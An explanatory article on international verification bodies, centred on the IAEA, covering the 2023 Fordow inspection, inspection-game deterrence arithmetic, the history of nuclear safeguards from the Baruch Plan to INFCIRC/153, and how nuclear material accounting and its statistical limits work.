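# International verification bodies for high-stakes technologies: how they are designed and when they are founded

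## What a verification body does

An international verification body is a standing organisation, with its own staff and legal powers, that gathers and judges evidence on whether states or companies are keeping rules they have accepted. Governments create such bodies where a broken rule could do great harm and where outsiders cannot see what goes on inside a plant, a firm or a ministry. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Others do comparable work on chemical weapons, nuclear tests, company accounts, money laundering and civil aviation. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) discusses proposals to copy the IAEA for artificial intelligence.

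On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran was enriching uranium (raising its share of the isotope U-235). They found that Iran had connected two cascades, or chains of linked centrifuges, in a way substantially different from the one it had described to the agency. The cascades, with 166 centrifuges each, were producing uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a level Iran had declared. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to roughly 90 per cent. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran had made the change on 16 January, after another unannounced inspection earlier that day. On 23 January the agency wrote to Iran that its safeguards agreement required notice before any such change, and two days later Iran provided a corrected description. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations,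 accounting and inspection, meant to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons.

Meanwhile, the inspectors had taken dust samples. Some particles in them contained up to 83.7 per cent U-235, according to the agency's report as quoted in The New Arab's *Iran has uranium particles enriched to nearly bomb grade* (2023). The particles alone do not show that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to that level, and the agency was still discussing their origin with Iran when it reported them.

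Most inspections are more routine than this. *A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* (Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei) describes a morning spent on the plant's accounting records, followed by four to six hours on foot carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. Inspectors check the seals they left on their last visit for tampering, check their cameras, and count spent fuel from a bridge over the storage pond while a colleague compares the count with the operator's report.

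### Five separate jobs

Making an international rule effective requires five tasks, which are easy to confuse. Setting the standard means writing down what the parties must and must not do. Monitoring means collecting observations such as camera footage, dust samples and stock records. Verifying means testing those observations against the rule and against the party's declaration, which is its own statement of what it holds and does. Judging compliance means formally deciding whether a party has broken its obligation. Enforcing means making a violator stop or penalizing it.

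At Fordow, states set the standard by negotiating the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards agreement that Iran concluded under it. IAEA staff did the monitoring and verification, and told Iran in writing that its conduct was inconsistent with the agreement. The agency's Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit and vote, decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. It did so on 12 June 2025, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but gives it some discretion over timing, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements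 between the two votes.

Enforcement lies outside the agency. Russia and China voted against the September report and hold vetoes in the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely. Yet when the same Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. The process for referring a case from inspectors to the Council was the same both times, but the politics among the Council's permanent members had changed.

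*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes several arrangements that divide the work differently. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects much as the IAEA does, and can suspend some of a member's rights, as it did with Syria in 2021. For anything harsher it depends on the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. Under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia inspected each other and took disputes to a joint commission that worked by consensus. When Russia stopped admitting American teams, there was no outside inspectorate to continue the inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention sets a standard but has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of the convention until defectors exposed it.

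The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors and passes the data to its member states, which decide for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear test. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards and audits how well governments apply them, but cannot ground an airline. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering, judges governments by them and publicly lists those that fall short. Banks and other governments then penalize listed countries by treating them with more caution.

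The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) comes closest to doing all five jobs. It sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies, inspects those firms, and can fine them or bar them from the work. It operates under one country's law and is backed by a securities regulator and courts, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW are backed only by their member governments.

### Facilities, auditors and governments

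These organisations also differ in how directly they check the hazard itself. IAEA and OPCW inspectors visit facilities and examine the material. The CTBTO belongs in the same group, although its sensors mostly operate from far away.

The PCAOB inspects the private auditors who check companies' accounts. The companies pay these auditors, which gives them a reason to be lenient. PCAOB staff therefore review the files of selected audits to judge whether the firm did enough work to support the opinion it signed. FATF and ICAO are further removed from the companies. Their assessors examine whether a country's government has the laws, regulators and trained people to supervise its own banks or airlines.

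A body that checks regulators or auditors, rather than inspecting sites or firms itself, can cover more of them with fewer people, but it learns less about each one. Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei report that in 2021 around 280 IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each, at nuclear sites alone. Nobody could staff visits on that scale to every bank in the world. But an assessor may find sound laws and competent regulators in a country where one bank is laundering money, and an inspector of auditors may find that an audit was careful even though the accounts are false.

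### When inspection deters cheating

An inspector who cannot punish may still prevent cheating, provided that somebody else will punish. Suppose a state gains G by cheating if nobody detects it and loses L if somebody does, and let p be the probability of detection. On average cheating is then worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L,

while compliance is worth zero. Cheating stops paying when

p > G / (G + L).

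Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from a game between an inspector and a state.

If a state gains G = 10 from undetected cheating and loses L = 40 when caught, the threshold is 10/50, so inspectors deter it if they would catch more than one violation in five. When the probability of detection, p, is 0.1, cheating brings an average gain of 5 (9 minus 4). When p is 0.3, it brings an average loss of 5 (7 minus 12). Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter cheating, as long as the penalty is heavy. If L drops to 10, the required probability rises to 0.5, and if L drops to 2.5, it rises to 0.8. No one can measure G and L for a real government, so the formula shows which factors matter and in which direction, but it can't be used to set an inspection quota.

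A verification body can at best control p, the chance that a violation is detected, while other governments control most of L, what the violator loses if caught. Before most of today's bodies existed, Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The consequences Ikle considered were world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it. Iran in 2026 shows how L can shrink once penalties have already been imposed. UN sanctions had returned in 2025, the United States and Israel had bombed the enrichment plants, and a veto stood in the way of further Security Council action.

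False alarms raise the threshold slightly. If honest states face a false accusation with probability a, and lose F when accused, compliance carries an expected loss of aF, and by Avenhaus's reasoning the threshold becomes (G + aF) / (G + L). With a = 0.1 and F = 10, the example moves from 0.20 to 0.22. False alarms can also discourage inspection. An inspector who trusts the other side to comply, and who finds false alarms harmful, would rather not inspect, and once inspections lapse, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector solves this by always verifying and by credibly announcing the inspection strategy beforehand. This is a fair argument for a permanent body with a legal duty to inspect, since a government deciding case by case will be tempted to skip inspections.

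Detection must also come before the violator has secured the gain. Avenhaus treats this in a separate model, where the gain grows for as long as the violation goes unnoticed. Suppose the gain grows evenly to 10 over a year, and detection brings a penalty of 4. A violator caught at the end of the year is still 6 ahead, while one caught after three months has gained 2.5 and lost 4. The break-even point comes a little before five months, so an annual inspection would not deter this violator even if it were certain to find the violation, but a less thorough inspection that came sooner might.

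Timing matters more with weapons, because most of the gain arrives at once. A state that has finished a bomb bargains from a stronger position and is more dangerous to punish, so G jumps at the same time as L shrinks. For this reason the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported in November 2026 that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's near-weapons-grade stock since the bombing of June 2025. Before the attacks, the agency put that stock at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

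Surprise matters for the same reason. Avenhaus also studied ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, which made the real p lower than planned. Whatever its motive, Iran changed the pipework at Fordow just after an inspection team had left. The next unannounced visit limited the delay in detecting the change to five days.

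### Transparency against security

Rival states rarely agree to as much inspection as it would take to deter cheating, even when both would be better off without an arms race. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to what they call the transparency–security trade-off: access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that help the other side in a war or an arms race.

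In their model, monitoring must be good enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or arm itself than keep the bargain. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal, even if both sides want one. In the earlier example, the probability of detection must be at least 0.2. If every form of access that achieves this also maps the inspected country's air defences, its government will refuse. Without this leakage, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

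Arms limits can sometimes be verified without letting inspectors in. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. They never agreed similar limits on armies and aircraft. Countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use, so these limits would have required on-site inspections, which Britain refused to accept. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low (the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard"), and its security depended partly on nobody knowing this.

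Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case of the trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing inspectors, above all at the presidential palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Captured recordings of his meetings show him and his officials weighing the danger that inspections posed to him. American officials read the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed inspectors, but they cannot establish that conclusion about the war.

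Clever design can sometimes make adequate verification acceptable to the states being inspected. When Washington and Moscow negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors having such access to its own plants. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a single Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

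In principle, a verification body's inspectors see everything and tell the other side only whether the state is complying. The inspected state has to trust them to keep the rest secret, and the infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows why it may not. In a 2026 letter to the IAEA, Iran pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on the Iranian nuclear programme and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. States also worry about exposing commercial secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method for verifying the ban on biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information.

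Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ widely in period and weaponry, and found the trade-off in each. Together these arms races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These case studies can show that the trade-off blocked particular agreements, but not how many others failed for a different reason, such as domestic politics, which earlier scholars thought the greater obstacle.

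### The main bodies

| Body | What it checks | Whom it checks |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and facilities, for diversion to weapons | States, through their nuclear sites |
| OPCW | Destruction of chemical weapons, and chemical production | States, through their military and industrial sites |
| CTBTO | Signs of nuclear test explosions | States |
| PCAOB | Quality of audits of companies listed in the United States | Private audit firms |
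| FATF | Laws and supervision against money laundering and terrorist financing | Governments |
| ICAO | Oversight of civil aviation safety and security | Governments |

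## How nuclear safeguards were founded, 1946 to 1972

The IAEA opened in 1957, but governments had been arguing over nuclear inspection since the end of the Second World War. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share nuclear science with other countries only when enforceable safeguards could prevent its use in weapons. Two months later the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control.

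### The Baruch Plan

The American government gave the problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had launched the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public works project. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of its report, which came out in March 1946. The committee concluded that inspectors could not make the world safe as long as governments ran their own nuclear industries. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous work, which according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* meant uranium mining, the plants that produced bomb material, and research on explosives. Countries could do other research and run the safer kinds of power reactor under licence from the authority.

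Inspectors would still have searched for illicit operations, mainly secret mining, but their job would have been easier. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would have broken the rules, so nobody would have had to judge what its owners intended.

Bernard Baruch, a presidential adviser, took a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He opened his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling delegates to choose between world peace and world destruction. Baruch kept international control of dangerous activities and added punishments for violators. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, reported five punishable offences, including possessing a bomb, illegally separating bomb material and seizing the authority's plants. Under Baruch's plan, no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Time's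 *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the hall, followed by delegates' private complaints that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then discuss controls. At the time, only the United States had atomic weapons. Under Baruch's sequence, it would have kept them while other countries handed their mines and plants to an authority that the Soviet Union expected the United States to dominate.

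Better drafting would probably not have closed this gap. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* notes that Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme within days of Hiroshima and had no intention of abandoning it. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, depicts Stalin and Foreign Minister Molotov as attentive to the talks but not necessarily convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In the summer of 1946, Congress also acted without waiting for an agreement, passing the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed.

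The commission adopted the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946), but the plan went no further. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an alternative in which countries would own their nuclear plants and an international commission would inspect them periodically, with extra inspections where it suspected a violation. Western governments rejected this because inspectors who visited known plants would miss secret ones. Roehrlich (2018) observes that these were much the same provisions that Western governments later made the core of the nuclear non-proliferation system. Unlike the later system, the Soviet version would also have covered the superpowers. The talks were deadlocked after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1951.

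### Atoms for Peace

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, which became known as "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to hold fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). The nuclear powers would deposit the material, and the agency would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. As deposits grew, less would remain for bombs. The speech did not call for inspection of national nuclear programmes, and Eisenhower saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide inspection system.

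By then, secrecy had failed to contain nuclear technology. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, the Soviet Union had exploded what the US government took for a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and American companies feared losing the reactor market to British and Canadian rivals. Fischer argues that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the choice was whether to attach controls to it.

The plan failed to bring about disarmament. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the bank, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

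Molotov saw another flaw in the scheme, and protested to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that it would spread weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed than he was. When the Soviets asked how the United States would stop the spread, the Americans could only reply that "ways could be found".

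Inspection returned to the agenda in August 1955, when scientists and officials from six governments, including the American and Soviet ones, met privately in Geneva to discuss how to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The Americans proposed adding radioactive tracers to nuclear fuel so that inspectors could follow it, but the scheme, drafted at short notice, proved impractical. An American task force estimated that a single moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

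The talks produced no system, but they alarmed the American side. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, wanted controls in place before the United States built reactors abroad, and believed that even India would start making nuclear weapons once it had plutonium. Smith reported that Atoms for Peace would give a number of countries nuclear skills sooner than they otherwise would have gained them. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to drop the programme but argued against it, because less scrupulous suppliers would take over the trade.

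### The bargain in the Statute

Eight Western-aligned countries, most of them uranium producers, wrote the first full draft of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in 1955. In July of that year the Soviet Union agreed to join. Between February and April 1956 a group of twelve, now including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, revised the text in closed sessions at the State Department and published no records. At the end the Soviet delegate suggested voting on the Statute as a whole instead of article by article, which let the group show unanimity although some articles were still in dispute. A conference of more than 80 states approved the text in New York that October, and Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, count 70 signatures on 26 October. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

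The agency would help countries obtain nuclear materials, equipment and training. In exchange, a country that received materials or equipment through it would promise not to use them for any military purpose, and would let inspectors check. On paper, these inspectors had broad rights, including access "at all times to all places and data" that concerned the safeguarded items. Rabi had compared the arrangement to a contract in which a country asking for a kilogram of enriched uranium would accept supervision of that kilogram, without opening all its other activities to inspection.

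The contract model made the bargain acceptable but also limited it. Joining the agency obliged a state only to pay its dues. A member could avoid inspection entirely by taking no supplies, or accept inspection of one reactor while running another uninspected. The Statute did not deal with secret weapons programmes, although the Western powers had rejected the Soviet plan of 1947 because it had the same weakness.

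India led the resistance even to this. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that let the agency take custody of surplus plutonium, saying it would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. India also opposed inspection of natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS research reactor, because countries with their own uranium would avoid inspection. It did not want safeguards to follow material through each later use either, because a country that began with the agency's help would then never be free of inspectors.

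Several developing countries called safeguards a new colonialism, and the Soviet Union took up their complaint. France also objected, because it resented American attempts to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and Canada kept most of the inspection article, but India won wording that limited the agency's rights to those relevant to each project.

To enforce its rules, the agency's Board could cut off assistance, demand the return of supplied material, suspend a member's privileges and report the member to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which held a veto in the Council, had proposed the link to it. Baruch's central demand, that no state be able to veto punishment for violations, had thus been dropped.

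Thailand, evidently with American prompting, proposed a late amendment to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that allowed any state to ask the agency to inspect any of that state's nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates wondered why any government would ask to be inspected, and the amendment passed without being taken very seriously. Twelve years later, it gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting the entire civilian nuclear programmes of states that had renounced nuclear weapons.

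### Rules for small reactors

The exchange could work only if countries came to the agency for supplies, and few did. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements directly with 42 countries, which let Congress choose the recipients and American officials apply the safeguards. In 1958 the United States also agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear community of France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, carry out inspections instead of the IAEA. The American representative on the agency's Board protested that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe.

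The decision also lost the agency Soviet support, because IAEA inspectors would now not inspect West Germany's nuclear industry, which Moscow distrusted more than any other. The Soviet Union sided with India on the Board, which held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first safeguards staff. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*.

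Japan and Canada ended the impasse in 1959 by asking the agency to safeguard three tons of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. The Board improvised terms for that case, then spent two years on general rules, which it adopted in January 1961 as Information Circular 26 (INFCIRC/26). The rules covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, in practice mostly research reactors.

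The rules for inspectors, which followed in June 1961, were cautious. A government could refuse any individual inspector. It received at least a week's notice of a normal visit, including the inspectors' names, when and where they would arrive, and what they would examine. It could also decide their route through the country. These visits were not a surprise, unlike the later inspection that exposed Iran's changes at Fordow. In 1962 the agency carried out its first inspection, checking the design of a Norwegian research reactor that ran at almost zero power.

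The Soviet Union changed its position in June 1963, when its delegate surprised the Board by voting to extend the rules to large reactors. He said his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Soviet relations with the United States had improved since the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union may have regretted helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the underlying cause was fear of West Germany. Roehrlich cites a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, who recalled that his country became "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards. With both superpowers in favour, the rules expanded quickly.

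| Year | Rules | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | INFCIRC/26 | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat |
| 1964 | Extension of INFCIRC/26 | Reactors of any size |
| 1965 | INFCIRC/66 | Reactors of any size, with clearer procedures |
| 1966 | INFCIRC/66, first revision | Also reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel |
| 1968 | INFCIRC/66, second revision | Also plants that make reactor fuel |
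| 1971 | INFCIRC/153 | All nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities |

The United States now told its partners to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. All of them except Japan objected at first because they preferred the officials they knew, but they agreed because they depended on American supplies. By June 1970 the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors. Each agreement still applied only to particular plants or materials.

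### A new treaty for an existing agency

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and President Kennedy had spoken of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s. The superpowers took up an idea Ireland had put to the UN in 1958 and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It recognised five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), and those that joined promised to work towards disarmament. In return for assurances about access to civilian technology, all other parties renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so inspection would no longer depend on where a country had bought its reactor.

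When the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, the IAEA's chief inspector, Rudolph Rometsch, told journalists not to expect the agency to cover the world with safeguards by the following Monday. The treaty contained little detail on how inspection would work, and each country had to conclude its own agreement with the agency. A committee open to all IAEA members met from June 1970 to March 1971 to write a model agreement. Forty-eight states took part, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which had little or no intention of joining the treaty.

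The negotiators disagreed most about how the agency would know where to look. The American delegate, Myron Kratzer, wanted it to have as much information as possible, but the resulting model agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets it require only the minimum it needs. South Africa proposed a stricter limit, confining inspectors to material that a state had reported. Hungary's delegate objected that each state would then decide alone what to declare, and most of the other delegates agreed. The agency would therefore start from a state's own declarations but could question them. The negotiators did not settle how far it could go in questioning them, and they deleted the definition of "verification" from the glossary. Governments returned to the issue in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

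Industrial countries worried that inspections would lead to espionage and disruption. The Euratom members secured a rule limiting routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" within a plant. They accepted that the agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if something looked wrong, a right it has almost never used.

The committee also lowered the aim of safeguards. In the treaty, the aim is to prevent diversion to weapons, whereas in INFCIRC/153 it is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Italy's delegate pointed out that inspectors could not stop a state from diverting nuclear material.

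Roehrlich sees this as a partial renegotiation that weakened the treaty. The committee probably could not have been much stricter, because West Germany, Italy and Japan, whose nuclear industries mattered most, would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspection would involve. Even with the milder text, the agreements with Japan and with Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not take effect until 1977.

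### Hiroshima and the spread of the bomb

The bombing of Hiroshima explains the plans of 1946 better than it explains the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, traces the first public proposal for safeguards to the three-nation declaration of November 1945, three months after the bombing. American insiders had raised the matter before the bombing. In April 1945 Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote that controlling the bomb would require rights of inspection that nobody had ever contemplated, and in June a group of physicists on the bomb project pressed for an international agreement. Hiroshima added public pressure, but that was hard to sustain. By June 1946, ten months after "the first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) was already treating it as a task in itself to keep the question before the public.

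The first proposals for international control, made soon after Hiroshima, failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a speech Eisenhower gave in 1953, eight years after the bombing, in response to the Soviet arsenal and the end of the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Developing countries joined the agency to get nuclear technology. Hiroshima put international control on the agenda, but states eventually agreed to it because of what they hoped to gain from nuclear energy as well as what they feared.

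Governments founded the IAEA ahead of the danger, but its inspection powers came later. In 1957 only three states had the bomb, and commercial nuclear power was still years away. The agency could not inspect a large reactor until 1964 or a reprocessing plant until 1966. In the meantime, France and China had become nuclear powers, and France had agreed to supply Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology. The superpowers strengthened safeguards after the Cuban missile crisis and the Chinese test, when they could see that nuclear weapons were spreading.

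As Rabi had feared, countries also provided civilian nuclear help before controls were in place. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research and that was not under IAEA safeguards.

The 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states that Kennedy warned of had not appeared by the mid-1970s, but that doesn't show that inspection prevented them. Although Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and worked for the agency until 1981, he names countries' own security needs as the deciding factor.

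Because inspections began before the treaty, its inspectors already had some practice. In 1967 ten IAEA inspectors tested their methods by following ten tons of used fuel through a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, and accounted for all but 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material.

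## Counting declared material: how IAEA accounting and inspection work

Nuclear safeguards are based on bookkeeping, much as they were when inspectors practised at West Valley in 1967. Governments report what nuclear material they have, plant operators record every movement of it, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with the material. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. These methods apply to material that a state has declared, and finding a secret plant requires others.

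### How much material matters, and how soon

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the agency works with a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making an explosive device cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

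| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide, 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | The same |
| Uranium below 20 per cent U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

Only the U-235 in enriched uranium counts, so Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent contained at most 265 kilograms of it, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

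The conversion times assume a well-prepared state, which has built the necessary plants, tested the process on substitute materials and assembled the rest of the weapon. Under an earlier edition of the glossary, quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The agency therefore checks highly enriched uranium monthly, aiming to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. By the same reasoning, it allows three months for plutonium still inside used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal in July 2025 because a check on its stock of highly enriched uranium was overdue.

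Monthly inspections do not guarantee a warning before a bomb is ready. A state that took highly enriched uranium metal the day after an inspection could finish bomb components in ten days, almost three weeks before inspectors returned. The agency may also accept a longer detection time in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared activity, since a state that diverted material would still need somewhere to process it.

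### Following a can of plutonium

Suppose a reprocessing plant fills a can with oxide containing two kilograms of plutonium and sends it to a factory that makes reactor fuel. The IAEA should have known about both plants long before the shipment. Governments must send it preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, and inspectors later compare the finished building with the drawings. Iran stopped following the rule on early design information in 2021, and the IAEA describes it as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the rule.

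The agency uses each plant's design to divide it into material balance areas, where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. If one step in the process is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a separate area around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and comes out without needing to know how the step works.

The can receives a batch name that is unique in its area at the time. The reprocessing plant records a shipment in grams of plutonium, the fuel factory records a receipt, and the government reports both to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. Agency staff match the two entries. If the factory measures less plutonium than the sender stated, it records the gap as a shipper/receiver difference. For trade between countries, the agency queries unmatched amounts down to about 0.002 of a significant quantity (16 grams of plutonium).

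About once a year, the factory takes a physical inventory, measuring or estimating every batch on hand. IAEA inspectors arrive during the count or soon after and work from the operator's list. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at a plutonium plant and a week at less sensitive sites, but they can make some routine visits unannounced.

The inspectors can weigh the can and check its label, or count the neutrons that the plutonium gives off. They can also measure its heat and, once they know the mix of isotopes, calculate the mass of plutonium. The most exact method is chemical analysis of a small sample at the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

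The agency usually sends the government preliminary results within 60 days of the inspection. After completing the accounts for the whole period, it sends a statement of its conclusions, including how much material it could not account for. It stops tracking the plutonium only when a reactor has consumed it, another state has taken responsibility for it, or it has become too dilute or too hard to recover to be of use.

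### Material unaccounted for

At the end of each period, the operator compares what the books imply with what the count found:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

A factory that opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280 should have 520 left. If it finds 518.5, it has 1.5 kilograms unaccounted for. At a reactor, where fuel comes in whole assemblies that inspectors can count, this difference should be zero, and any other figure suggests at least a record-keeping mistake. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error. The difference can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

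The agency therefore asks whether measurement error could explain the gap. Its benchmarks, which date from operating experience in the 1970s, put the expected standard error at 0.2 per cent for a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5 per cent for a plutonium fuel factory and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. For a large reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that comes to

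0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities.

An error of this size makes the annual balance almost useless for detecting the theft of enough material for one bomb. Suppose the agency sets its alarm threshold so that measurement error alone would trigger an alarm one time in a hundred. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is a gap of 2.33 standard errors, or 186 kilograms. Diverting 8 kilograms raises the chance of an alarm from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. The chance of detection would reach 90 per cent only if a state took about 289 kilograms, or 36 significant quantities.

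In this kind of diversion, the operator does not need to falsify the inventory, because the loss is too small to distinguish from measurement error. The operator can also reduce the apparent loss by overstating how much plutonium left as waste, unless inspectors verify the waste too.

Counting the material more often makes missing material easier to detect, because less passes through the plant between counts. This plant handles about 667 kilograms in a month, so a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kilograms. With the same alarm rule, the chance of detecting 8 kilograms taken in that month rises to 13 per cent. In a week the plant handles 154 kilograms, the error falls to 1.5 kilograms, and the chance of detection exceeds 99 per cent.

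Fifty-two tests a year would also give a plant with no missing material about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If inspectors raise the threshold so that false alarms occur in only one year in a hundred, they still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting that the 8 kilograms are missing. Real plants do less well than this arithmetic suggests, because operators cannot empty every pipe and tank each week. Instead, they keep a running record for each item and estimate the material inside the equipment that they cannot measure, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The IAEA calls this near-real-time accountancy.

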